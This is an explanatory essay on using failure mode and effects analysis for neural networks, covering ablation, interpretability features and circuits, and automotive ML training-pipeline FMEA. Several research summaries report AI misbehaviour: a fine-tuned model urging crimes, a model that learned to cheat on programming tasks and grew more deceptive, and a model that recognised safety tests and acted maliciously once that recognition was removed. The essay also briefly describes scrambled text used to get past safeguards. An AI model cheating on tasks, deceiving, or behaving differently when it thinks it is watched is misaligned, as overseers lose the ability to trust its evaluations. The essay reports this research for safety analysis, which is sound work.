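An analyst might ignore what each part is for and consider only how losing it would affect the whole network. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks use a method of this kind called ablation, in which they remove a part, or replace its output with something uninformative, and measure what changes.

Removing parts one at a time reveals little when many parts contribute to the same function. Subramanian and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed 30% to 50% of a language model's weights without retraining it, although performance collapsed quickly beyond a threshold. For most single weights, the correct worksheet entry would therefore be "no noticeable effect". Someone who read only those rows might conclude that the network could do without all of those weights at once.

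Some networks also seem to compensate when parts of them are removed, which researchers call self-repair. The first known example came from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in a task where the model finishes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, which are parts that move information from one word to another, copy the right name, "Mary", to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that when researchers remove all three, two later heads that normally make the right name less likely do so less strongly, which accounts for 39% of the repair. Other heads that had contributed little begin to make the name more likely. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair across models of several sizes and families, but it rarely made up for the whole loss.

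A kettle with a standby relay would survive the loss of its main relay in much the same way, but the standby relay is on the drawing and has its own rows in the FMEA, whereas nobody designed the backups in GPT-2 Small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds these backups by removing the main group of parts and then testing which of the remaining parts have become important. This works when researchers already know the main group. An analyst who didn't know it would have to try combinations. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 487,344 groups of three. A Llama model with 3 billion weights has 672 heads and about 50 million groups of three.

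*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes that these networks repair themselves. It argues that the heads that appear to react are counterweights, which already oppose the main heads in the intact model. It also cites earlier work in which the method of ablation, such as setting a part's output to zero or to its average, changed which parts looked important. Whichever account is right, an analyst who records the effect of losing one head must also state how the experimenter removed it and which other parts were still working.

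### Whether layers do better

Layers look more like hardware parts than weights do. A large language model is a stack of similar blocks, each with an attention layer, a feed-forward layer and steps that rescale the numbers, and the same types recur in models from different companies. Layers also have an exact specification for their arithmetic. If a layer multiplies a table of inputs by a table of weights, a program can check the result by adding up the input rows, multiplying that total by the weights, and comparing the answer with the sum of the output rows. The two should match, apart from rounding. Huang and colleagues applied this check only to the types of layer where faults did the most harm. It recovered 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults while covering less than a third of the matrix arithmetic.

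A modest catalogue of failures by layer type may therefore be possible for corrupted numbers. When Huang and colleagues compared the parts of the last block, the most fragile in all three models was the step that compresses the feed-forward layer's output back to its normal width. Yu and colleagues found super weights in the same type of step. Faults in the last three or four blocks did more harm than faults in earlier blocks, because fewer layers remained to dampen the error.

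*When Neurons Fail* (2017) derives a theoretical upper limit on the output error, and this limit grows exponentially with the number of layers the error passes through. The limit describes the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the measurements, but an analyst who used it to rate layers could rank them in roughly the wrong order.

In other measurements, vulnerability varies irregularly from layer to layer. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) reports that when faults were injected into one layer at a time in several networks, only a few layers in each were highly vulnerable, and their positions differed between designs. When Huang and colleagues corrupted a language model's stored record of the text so far, accuracy was 82.5% with the fault in layer 8 and 73.3% with it in layer 9, so a single catalogue entry for that type of layer would describe neither layer well.

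Layer types help much less when the numbers are intact. The designer specifies a layer's arithmetic, but its contribution to the answer comes from training. Salay and colleagues call a network's layers a "generic execution layer" for this reason, and they warn that retraining a network on slightly different data can arbitrarily change the structure it learns. Treating whole layers as the components doesn't avoid self-repair either. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes an earlier study in which researchers found compensation between layers in the model Chinchilla 7B.

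Researchers can still use layers to sort a network's mistakes. *Fibres of Failure* (2018) grouped the errors of one handwritten-digit classifier by the activity in two of its late layers and found 39 failure modes, including the three main ways it misread noisy images of the digit 5. These groups can help someone correct that classifier, but they came from its own mistakes on badly corrupted images. An analyst with a different classifier would have to collect and group that classifier's mistakes.

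## Features and circuits found by interpretability as components

A single weight or neuron makes a poor FMEA component because nobody can say what it is for. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, have looked for better units. The one they use most is the feature, a direction or pattern in the network's internal activity that they associate with a concept, such as dogs or sarcasm. If features are real parts of a network, an analyst could write "represents sarcasm" in the function column of an FMEA worksheet and ask how that function might fail.

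### How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the activations *x* at one point in the model and converts them into another list of numbers *f*, usually a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

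*f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)*

*x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec*

Here *σ* is a simple function that sets weak or negative values to zero. Each entry in *f* is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of *W_dec* is that feature's direction. The full set of features is called a dictionary. Training adjusts the numbers in both steps to minimize

*‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)*

The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activity that the features fail to reproduce. The second penalizes having many features active at once, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

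### How researchers trace circuits

A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out a computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding circuits in Anthropic's models. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward layers. They can then run the model with the transcoder's features in place of those layers.

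For a given prompt, researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one by multiplying the earlier feature's strength by the weight of the connection between them. These contributions form an attribution graph, a diagram that runs from the words of the prompt to the answer and is the closest equivalent a neural network has to the kettle's circuit diagram.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the graph for 36 + 59 has separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. On the other, features for the approximate size of the two numbers lead to a feature for sums near 92. Later features combine these results into 95.

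### Trial rows for one feature

OpenAI researchers found a feature in the company's language model GPT-4o and measured what it does, which makes it a good candidate for an FMEA worksheet. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave broadly. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4o on thousands of wrong answers in a single subject. A copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

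The team compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after this training, on 44 test prompts. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen the most, strengthened each one in the original model, and identified the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehavior. The strongest of the ten is usually active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature.

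An analyst might state its function as "active when the model reads or writes the speech of a malicious character, and inactive when the model answers a user in its normal role". Nobody at OpenAI wrote that requirement, and the causes and some of the effects below are also guesses:

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect on answers | Basis for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active when it should not be | Training on wrong advice, or a prompt that asks the model to play a villain | Recommends crimes, in the style of a comic villain | Researchers strengthened the feature in a healthy model |
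| Inactive when it should be active | Training that suppresses the feature too broadly | Unconvincing villains in fiction, or failure to recognize a malicious character | Guess |
| Active at the wrong strength | A small share of bad training data, or excessive steering | No visible change if slightly too strong, incoherent answers if much too strong | Measurements during training and steering |
| Read wrongly downstream | Later layers treat a quoted character's speech as the model's own | Adopts the character's views when asked only to summarize them | Guess |

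The first three failure modes resemble entries on the military standard's checklist, such as "fail to start when required". The fourth has no equivalent for a weight. An analyst who treats features as components could write that the bear classifier's snow feature worked properly but later layers wrongly used it as evidence of a bear.

The effects are also specific enough to tell features apart. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. On a worksheet, the two features would have different end effects and probably different severity scores.

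### Ablation and steering as fault injection

Interpretability researchers can imitate a feature's failure modes and observe the effects, much as an engineer can hold a relay's contacts shut to see what happens when it sticks. Ablating a feature imitates "inactive when it should be active". Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, which imitates "active when it should not be" or "active at the wrong strength", depending on the prompt and the multiple. The software package *circuit-tracer* lets users set features to any value in models that have a ready-made transcoder.

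Ameisen and colleagues injected faults of this kind into the addition circuit by reversing the sign of a feature's activity. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model confidently gave 98 as the answer to 36 + 59. The tens digit was still right because the path for the sum's rough size was mostly unaffected. An analyst could enter "last digit lost" as the local effect and "wrong sum, off by a few" as the end effect. The exact wrong answer is harder to predict. The 98 looks as though the model had added 9 to 9 instead of 6 to 9. But when they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would suggest.

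The predictions are also less reliable further along the circuit. Over pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. When the researchers disturbed the model, the result one layer later was fairly similar to what the graph's version of the model predicted, but the discrepancies compounded over the following layers. An FMEA relies on predictions across many layers because it traces each failure to its end effect at the model's output.

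Their experiments also tend to show large effects. The researchers usually disturbed several related features together, held the attention patterns fixed, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest change. These choices are reasonable for confirming that a circuit exists, and the results may suit a worst-case severity score, but they aren't a good estimate of the typical effect of one feature failing. Self-repair can make the measured effects smaller, which is why *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) warns that a single pass of such tests will undercount the neurons that make a model refuse harmful requests.

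"Inactive when it should be active" is the hardest of the four failure modes to find, because an attribution graph normally includes only active features. It won't show an inactive feature unless the analyst already suspects that feature. For example, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress "can't answer" features. If something suppresses them wrongly, the model makes up an answer. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin".

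No published FMEA appears to use a model's features as its components. The closest work uses neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) silenced selected neurons in a language model tuned on reactor text, sorted the resulting errors into three failure modes, and considered how each could affect safety. With one neuron silenced, the model wrote "Bushel-Wall Reactor", presumably for "boiling water reactor", which the study treats as a communication hazard in a control room. The analysis resembles the middle columns of an FMEA, but it covers only a few neurons that seemed important rather than every component.

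### How much of the model the features leave out

Of the five conditions for a usable list, features come closest to meeting the fourth, that an analyst can trace one failure at a time. The fifth is that the units together make up the whole system. Reconstruction error matters here because any part of the network that the features fail to reproduce has no rows on the worksheet.

Ameisen and colleagues trained a dictionary of 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and one of 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku. These errors accumulate when the features replace every feed-forward layer. With this replacement, the small model chose the same next word as the original on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones.

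Tracing a single prompt works better because the researchers add back the missing activity, which appears in the graph as "error nodes". These nodes influence later features but have no inputs or interpretation. Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on features instead of error nodes. For one prompt in the small model, the stricter score was 0.61 and the more lenient was 0.80. Removing nodes to make a graph readable lowers the scores further. Cutting another graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced its lenient score from 0.87 to 0.70.

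The 21.7% reconstruction error is a share of the model's activity on fairly ordinary text, and it puts no limit on the share of failures. An analyst therefore can't treat it the way Vesely and colleagues treated their amplifiers' unstudied failure modes.

The error can also be much larger on unusual inputs, where failures are more likely. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software with its letters scrambled to get past safeguards. The model refused, but almost all the graph's nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. An analyst therefore couldn't use the graph to find out what could make that refusal fail.

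The graphs also omit steps that happen in the attention layers. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose B because a feature marked B as the right option. The graph didn't show how the model had settled on 1945, because that step happened in the attention layers. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) has since added attention patterns to the graphs, which narrows this gap but doesn't remove the error nodes.

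### Features split as the dictionary grows

A larger dictionary leaves less of the model unexplained, but it also changes what the components are. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight dictionaries for the same point in GPT-2 Small. The third column here shows how many rows an FMEA would need with four failure modes per feature:

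| Features in the dictionary | Reconstruction error (mean squared) | Worksheet rows |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 3,072 |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 24,576 |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 196,608 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 393,216 |

Increasing the number of features 128-fold reduced the error by 58%, but the last doubling reduced it by only 6%. At the same four rows per feature, the 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku would need 120 million rows.

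A larger dictionary can contain features that a smaller one lacks. When Leask and colleagues compared a dictionary of 768 features with one of 1,536, they found 657 features in the larger one with no close match in the smaller, including one for the phrase "make sure". An analyst who had completed a worksheet for the smaller dictionary would have missed all 657, and nothing on the worksheet would have shown that they were missing.

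Other features are finer versions of ones already in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier example in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary. Features can also merge. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each color and shape, while a larger one has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because the training penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. In GPT-2 Small, the team found that a feature for Albert Einstein could be broken down into features for science, famous people and Germany, among others.

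They conclude that no dictionary size gives a list of features that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and they leave open whether such a list exists. But Ameisen and colleagues saw the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found none, and features became more specialized as the dictionary grew.

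Feature splitting would distort the ratings in an FMEA as well as its length. Suppose a feature is wrongly active in 3 conversations out of 1,000, and a larger dictionary splits it into three features that are each wrongly active in 1 out of 1,000. Each new feature's row has a lower occurrence score than the original row. Its severity may also look lower, because ablating one of the three features leaves the other two working. A failure mode could therefore drop below the threshold for action even though the model had not changed.

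Analysts could avoid this by grouping related features and treating each group as a component. Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand to simplify their graphs, but they choose the groups to suit the prompt. Three features for the word "digital" belong together when the model is working out an acronym, because only the first letter matters, but they might not belong together for other prompts. Two analysts could group the same features differently and produce different lists.

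### Looking for units in the weights instead

Two other approaches look for units in the weights themselves. One, parameter decomposition, tries to write a finished network's weights as a sum of many simple pieces. Training adjusts the pieces so that they add up to the original weights and only a few are needed for any one input. If it succeeds, each piece is a candidate component. This is attractive for an FMEA because, if the pieces add up to the whole network, every part of it has a row in the table. The analyst would still have to work out what each piece is for, and a different division of the same weights might add up equally well.

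Weight-sparse training forces most of a network's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections and the network's circuits are small enough to draw. This is closer to hardware practice than analyzing an ordinary network after training, because engineers design machines so that others can inspect them. But an analyst can't apply the method to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

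### Labels as specifications

The second condition is that each unit has a specification that defines failure. Researchers write a feature's label after seeing what the feature does, so the label describes its behavior rather than specifying what it should do. These descriptions can also be wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes labels that are too generic, such as "animals" for a neuron active only on dogs, and labels that are too specific, such as "black cat" for a neuron active on all cats.

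Either mistake would create false rows on a worksheet. If the neuron is labeled "black cat", its normal response to a white cat would be listed as "active when it should not be". If it is labeled "animals", its silence on a horse would be listed as "inactive when it should be active". Such mistakes are easy to make even in arithmetic, where researchers can check a feature on every two-digit sum. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature responded to any sum ending in 5, but it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Under the first label, the feature would have been counted as failing every time the model added 7 and 8.

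Even an accurate label describes only what a feature does, so the analyst has to decide what it should do. The analyst required the toxic persona feature to stay inactive in ordinary conversation because of their own view of how a chatbot should behave. Such a requirement is easy to set for a feature linked to crime, but it is hard to say when the "first person narrative" feature, another of the ten that Wang and colleagues found, should be active.

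Features and circuits are further from meeting the conditions about recurrence and past failures. The toxic persona feature had similar effects in many differently trained copies of GPT-4o, so findings about it in one copy are evidence about the others. But all the copies came from the same original model, and no catalogue pools the failures of matching features across unrelated models. The experiments show what happens when someone disturbs a feature, but they don't measure how often it goes wrong in use.

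### Features as a means of detection

The best argument for using features in an FMEA is that they can reveal a failure before it appears in the model's behavior. Wang and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, then tested them for misbehavior. They detected it when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the computer code was insecure. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of either dataset was bad and the misbehavior score was still zero. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the same tests but was more deceptive in others. An analyst could therefore list the feature in the worksheet's detection column and give the failure a better detection score than behavioral tests alone would justify.

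This doesn't show that features can make a list complete, because the team already knew which failure it was looking for. They describe their case as relatively straightforward, since the misbehavior was easy to provoke and recognize, and the extra training was brief. When they repeated the first step using only the training data, without the test prompts that bring out the misbehavior, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 whose activity rose the most. But the next step finds out which of those features matter by steering each one and measuring a known kind of misbehavior. The method works backwards from a failure to a component, as a fault tree does, whereas an FMEA has to start with the component.

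A more recent method starts from a fixed list, the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a model's vocabulary. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) calculate, for each token, the direction in the model's activity that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They call the space these directions form the J-space. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the direction for "Soccer" was strongly active just before the model answered. When they swapped that direction for the one for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby".

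The J-space can also reveal failures that tests miss. In some safety evaluations, representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active inside the model, which suggests that it had recognized the situation as a test. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious behavior that it had not otherwise shown. In a model trained to write malicious code, representations of "secretly" and "trick" were active. An analyst who rated detection from the models' outputs alone would have been too optimistic about catching these failures.

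Because the vocabulary fixes the list, two analysts studying the same model would start with the same components, which isn't true of a dictionary from a sparse autoencoder. But the list leaves out a lot. It has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write, its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers, and the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Even so, removing much of the J-space's content reduced accuracy on questions that need two steps of reasoning to almost zero, while simple classification was hardly affected. If so small a share of a model's activity can matter that much, the 21.7% that the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku don't reproduce could contain something equally important.

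## FMEA of the training pipeline in automotive practice

Engineers can analyze the process that produced a neural network, which avoids having to decide what the network's parts are. Manufacturers already analyze factory processes with process FMEA, whose units are steps such as "fit the switch". The training pipeline also divides into steps, from collecting data to training the network and installing it in a vehicle, and each step can go in the first column of a worksheet.

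In *Introducing the ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) apply process FMEA to machine learning (ML) in this way. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and Seifert works at TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company. They have put their worksheet online, with many entries already filled in, for anyone to use and change.

### Treating the model as the output of a process

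Zeller writes in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* that AI is hard to assess partly because people can't easily break it down into functional blocks they understand. A training pipeline is easier to break down, because people planned its steps and can say what each is for. For example, the "Validate Data" step should ensure that the data are accurate, complete and free of significant errors, so an analyst can ask how the step might fail to do so.

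Schmitt and colleagues treat the model as the output of this process. For each step, a team states what the step contributes, lists the ways it can fail, looks for causes, and matches each cause with a known good practice. The team also scores each row for severity, occurrence and detection. It multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN), which is a flawed measure, and starts with the highest-scoring rows.

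Examining the process can also lead to a more precise diagnosis. At Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, held online later in 2025, the authors gave the example of mistakes made by a perception system, the part of a vehicle that interprets sensor data. The images used for training could be good, but the people who labeled them could have made the same mistake throughout. A team that concluded only that it needed better training data might then collect more images, which would not help unless it also corrected the labeling.

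### The eleven steps

The paper divides the pipeline into eleven steps and describes 37 potential failures:

| Step | Failures | One example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | 3 | The team asks for too little data |
| 2. Collect data | 3 | The data do not match the request |
| 3. Ingest data | 3 | A security breach exposes sensitive data |
| 4. Validate data | 3 | Anomalies go unnoticed |
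| 5. Preprocess data | 3 | Wrong scaling distorts relationships in the data |
| 6. Train model | 3 | The model fits its training examples too closely |
| 7. Tune model | 3 | Irrelevant inputs make the model less accurate |
| 8. Analyze model | 3 | The team relies on a single measure of performance |
| 9. Deploy model | 6 | The team has no way to return to an earlier version |
| 10. Validate model | 4 | The test data are unrepresentative |
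| 11. Analyze model feedback | 3 | Performance drifts and nobody notices |

"Ingest" means bringing data from different vehicles and teams into one store. Deployment comes before validation because, as the authors explained at the event, a team usually trains a model on cloud computers and then has to reshape it to fit the smaller processor in the vehicle. The reshaped model is in effect new, so the team has to test it before vehicles use it on the road.

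Some of the 37 failures overlap. A late request, late collection and late ingestion can all leave a model with outdated data, such as images from the wrong season. Listing them separately is reasonable because a different team may be responsible for each delay, but it makes the list look broader than it is.

The entries also vary in how informative they are for an engineer. Alongside the 37 failures, the paper gives examples of problems with sensor data, such as cameras and lidar (a laser scanner) being out of sync, messages lost in transmission, and dust on a lens. For a dirty lens, it suggests comparing current readings with a recorded baseline. "Inadequate feature engineering", one of the 37, is much less specific about what to check.

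### From a guide word to a best practice

A guide word is a short prompt, such as "missing" or "too little", that helps a team think of ways a step could go wrong. For the "Preprocess Data" step, in which a team cleans raw data and converts them into a form suitable for training, the paper works through three rows:

| Guide word | Failure mode | Cause | Best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Insufficient data preprocessing | Poor handling of missing values | Standardize data cleaning |
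| Incorrect | Insufficient data preprocessing | Wrong normalization or scaling | Automate feature engineering |
| Too little | Insufficient data preprocessing | Inadequate feature engineering | Document every transformation |

Normalization and scaling put different measurements on a common range. Feature engineering means choosing and calculating the inputs the model learns from. These "features" are different from the ones that interpretability researchers find inside a network.

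All three rows have the same failure mode, so most of the information is in the cause column. The paper calls these causes "potential failures" when it describes the pipeline. The failure-mode column is supposed to contain failure modes of the model, but insufficient preprocessing is a problem in a pipeline step and doesn't specify what the model then does. The worksheet therefore mixes the step and model levels, which makes it harder to check for gaps.

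Some of the best practices don't fit their causes either. Automated feature engineering might find a useful input the team had overlooked, but wouldn't necessarily correct a wrong scale. For a badly chosen training algorithm, the paper recommends tuning the algorithm's settings, which leaves the team with the same algorithm. Schmitt and colleagues give better advice for that failure in their conference slides, where they recommend making sure everyone understands the problem, documenting the available data, and comparing several models. A team should therefore treat the worksheet's ready-made entries as suggestions.

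A more specific row can work well. Suppose a team scales distances from a lidar by dividing them by the sensor's maximum range, which is 250 meters. During training, a pedestrian 50 meters away becomes 0.20. But the software in the truck still has the range of an older sensor, 200 meters, so it turns the same distance into 0.25. The model learned that 0.25 means 62.5 meters, so it places the pedestrian 12.5 meters too far away, and the truck may brake late. The team can detect this by running one recording through both programs and checking that the scaled values match. (The numbers are invented.)

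### Steps as components

The scaling row works because the step has an exact specification and the analyst can trace the mistake to its effect. Pipeline steps in general meet the first of the five conditions for a usable list fairly well, which is that the same type of unit recurs. Nearly every ML project collects data, trains a model and tests it, so a mistake in one project is evidence about others.

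However, different teams can divide the work differently. Schmitt and colleagues drew up their own pipeline although several others were already in use, and at the event they said they expected pipelines to differ between industries, companies and research teams. Outside the car industry, *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied FMEA to software that generates images from text, and calls it "non-trivial" to decide what such an analysis should cover. Its researchers chose three parts of the development pipeline after interviewing experts and holding workshops with artists.

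Only some steps meet the second condition, a specification that defines failure. Software can check every record against a data format because the format is exact, but it can test for "insufficient data" only if someone has specified how much data is enough. Otherwise, a team may not discover the shortage until the model performs badly.

The third condition is a record of past failures. At the event, the authors said they had listed every failure mode and cause they could think of. Their worksheet is therefore more like ISO's agreed lists of machine faults than a catalogue of counted failures, although it began with six authors instead of a standards committee. They have since started a group in which organizations can compare experiences, but they plan to keep the discussion general to protect trade secrets, which will make it hard to count failures.

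The fourth condition requires that an analyst can trace the effect of one failure at a time. A team can do this by deliberately introducing a mistake and retraining the model. OpenAI researchers did something similar when they trained copies of GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad advice. But each test requires a training run, and another model might respond differently to the same mistake.

### Two steps added a year later

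The fifth condition is that the units together make up the whole system. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds two steps to the original eleven. In "Step Zero", the team defines the problem and analyzes the hazards of the whole system. In the new "Step 5", the team constructs the ground truth or the reward signal. Ground truth means the answers the team treats as correct during training, such as the label "contains a cyclist" on an image. A reward signal is a score that the model learns to maximize.

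A team can make serious mistakes in either of these steps. Suppose developers train a robot to walk by rewarding it for every second it stays upright. The robot may learn to stand still, even though the sensor data are accurate and the training program works correctly.

The first paper already mentions both problem definition and labels, so neither was new in 2025. It includes problem definition in requesting data, gives clear problem definition as a remedy for incomplete requests, and mentions labels in an example of data cleaning. But none of the 37 failures it describes is a wrong label, even though the authors used labeling mistakes at the event to show what their method could uncover. A team that worked only from those 37 failures could complete every row without asking whether its labels were right.

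The original list therefore did not include every component, although listing them all is usually the easier half of the completeness claim. An analyst studying a kettle usually works from a parts list that someone else wrote, but Schmitt and colleagues wrote both the list of steps and the worksheet, so a step they forgot would be missing from both.

Judging by the follow-up's subtitle, "Lessons from Applications of Machine Learning Safety", the authors apparently found these gaps by using the method. That is a good reason to prefer the thirteen-step version, but they found two missing steps within a year and may well find more. For example, the original eleven steps include none for choosing a model that someone else has already trained, although many developers start from one.

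*The ML FMEA in Action* also replaces the usual criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, which proved ambiguous for ML development. Occurrence would be hard to rate because a team may choose a training algorithm only once in a project, whereas a factory that fits thousands of switches a day can count how many are upside down.

The 2025 paper was conceptual and stated that the method still had to be demonstrated on a real project. By the time of the event, Torc had been trying it on one of its own models for several months. The follow-up presents applications to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot, and calls the method "proven". These applications illustrate the benefits of the two added steps. To show that the worksheet catches the failures that matter, a team would also have to compare it with the failures its model later had.

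### When every row is in order and the model is still wrong

At the event, the authors summed up the idea behind the method: "if we have a quality process we'll have a quality model." This assumption is reasonable in a factory, where engineers have already designed the kettle and can analyze that design with its own FMEA. The process FMEA only has to make sure that each kettle matches the design. A neural network's behavior comes from training, and nobody designs it in such detail. A team can therefore carry out every step correctly and still have no design to compare the model with.

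For the classifier that used snow as evidence of a bear, suppose the team has 1,000 photographs: 490 of bears on snow, 10 of bears on grass, 490 of dogs on grass and 10 of dogs on snow. Every file is intact and every label is right. A model that uses only the background would classify 980 of the photographs (98%) correctly.

The worksheet recommends cross-validation, in which a team repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, and a final test on examples kept out of training. If the team splits the photographs at random, the test photographs will have roughly the same mix of backgrounds as the training photographs, so the model's score will stay near 98% in both tests even though the model is wrong about every dog on snow.

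A careful team could find this problem through some of the 37 failures, particularly "incomplete or insufficient data" and an unrepresentative test set. The paper also recommends testing with real-world data, which might include a dog on snow. But the team has to decide which conditions the test set should represent before it can confirm that the set is representative, and a team that hadn't thought of snow could honestly complete the row without including it.

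Schmitt and colleagues describe their method as one part of a safety management system and a safety case. When someone at the event asked how it would cover unknown unknowns in perception, they answered that it wasn't a complete solution, but that working through each step with experts could bring up problems the team hadn't considered. In their view, a safety case needs evidence from simulation, closed courses and public roads about how the model behaves. The ML FMEA supports a separate claim about how the team developed the model.

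This answers the objection well because it no longer requires a sound process to guarantee a sound model. But the authors also make stronger claims. They say the worksheet can serve as a checklist to ensure a team has missed no critical step, though the first version lacked two steps that they later added. They also say the worksheet can support a claim that the team developed the pipeline with "the highest level of rigor".

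At the event, they were more cautious about rigor and said that a hazard analysis of the whole system has to set the required level. In an example with made-up numbers, they took a safety target of 10 failures per billion hours and suggested that a team could use it to work out how accurate a set of 1,000 images must be. An analyst can add up the failure rates of the kettle's parts, but no comparable general formula converts a number of bad images into failures per hour, so the team would have to measure the effect on its own model.

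### What the standards ask for

The car industry has several documents on the safety of AI, and the ML FMEA is meant to help developers follow them. Schmitt and colleagues describe what developers should do under ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC TR 5469. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the newer ISO/PAS 8800.

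| Document | Subject | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Harm from functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse | Identify insufficiencies in the specification and data for ML, and analyze how the model was trained |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI | Lists FMEA "at the process level" as a method, with little guidance |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI safety in road vehicles | Find faults and errors that could violate AI safety requirements, analyze their causes, and develop countermeasures |

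ISO 21448 applies to mistakes like the bear classifier's. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes the standard's subject as the safety of the intended function in an "otherwise fault-free system". A developer following the standard therefore has to consider harm that can occur when nothing has broken. Adee's thesis on highly automated driving notes that the standard refers to FMEA and fault tree analysis as ways to do this.

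Developers must also address the risk that remains after the analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that, under ISO 21448, developers set a limit on acceptable risk and turn it into measurable targets for simulation, test tracks and public roads. These tests may reveal a failure that nobody listed, but only if the situation that triggers it occurs during testing.

ISO/PAS 8800 could help with vague entries such as "insufficient data". It calls for developers to link every AI safety requirement to dataset requirements, in both directions. For example, if a vehicle must detect pedestrians at night, the dataset might need at least 20,000 night-time images of pedestrians (an invented figure). If it had only 5,000, any two engineers would agree that the "Collect Data" step had failed. The required number could still be wrong, since nobody knows in advance how many images are enough, but a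 reviewer could see and challenge it.

The document also requires developers to get any modified AI system approved again before returning it to service. If the team retrains the model on new data, it therefore has to reconsider the ML FMEA rows for those data.

According to Schmitt and colleagues, these standards state what developers must achieve but prescribe no specific technique that covers the whole pipeline. The ML FMEA is such a technique, but following a standard's advice to use FMEA doesn't show that the resulting list is complete.

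### Starting from the model's errors

A pipeline worksheet needs severity scores that can't be worked out from the pipeline alone. Missing labels for pedestrians, for example, are worse than missing labels for litter bins because of what the vehicle might do as a result. The authors said at the event that the worksheet takes its severity scores from an FMEA of the whole system and supplies occurrence scores to it.

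An analyst can supply the missing link by starting from the errors that the model makes. Salay, Angus and Czarnecki did this in 2019, six years before the ML FMEA, in *A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving*. Their method, CFMEA, adapts FMEA to classifiers, and they applied it to a case study in automated driving. According to the survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), CFMEA identifies failure modes and levels of risk in perception models.

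Errors are easier to define for a classifier than for most of the pipeline. A model that labels each object as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a vehicle or background can confuse these labels in 12 ways, and an analyst can rate each confusion by its effect on the vehicle. Mistaking a pedestrian for background could be fatal, whereas mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian might only make the vehicle slow down more than necessary. An FMEA table with a row for each confusion includes every wrong label, but the analyst can't tell from it which pedestrians the model will miss.

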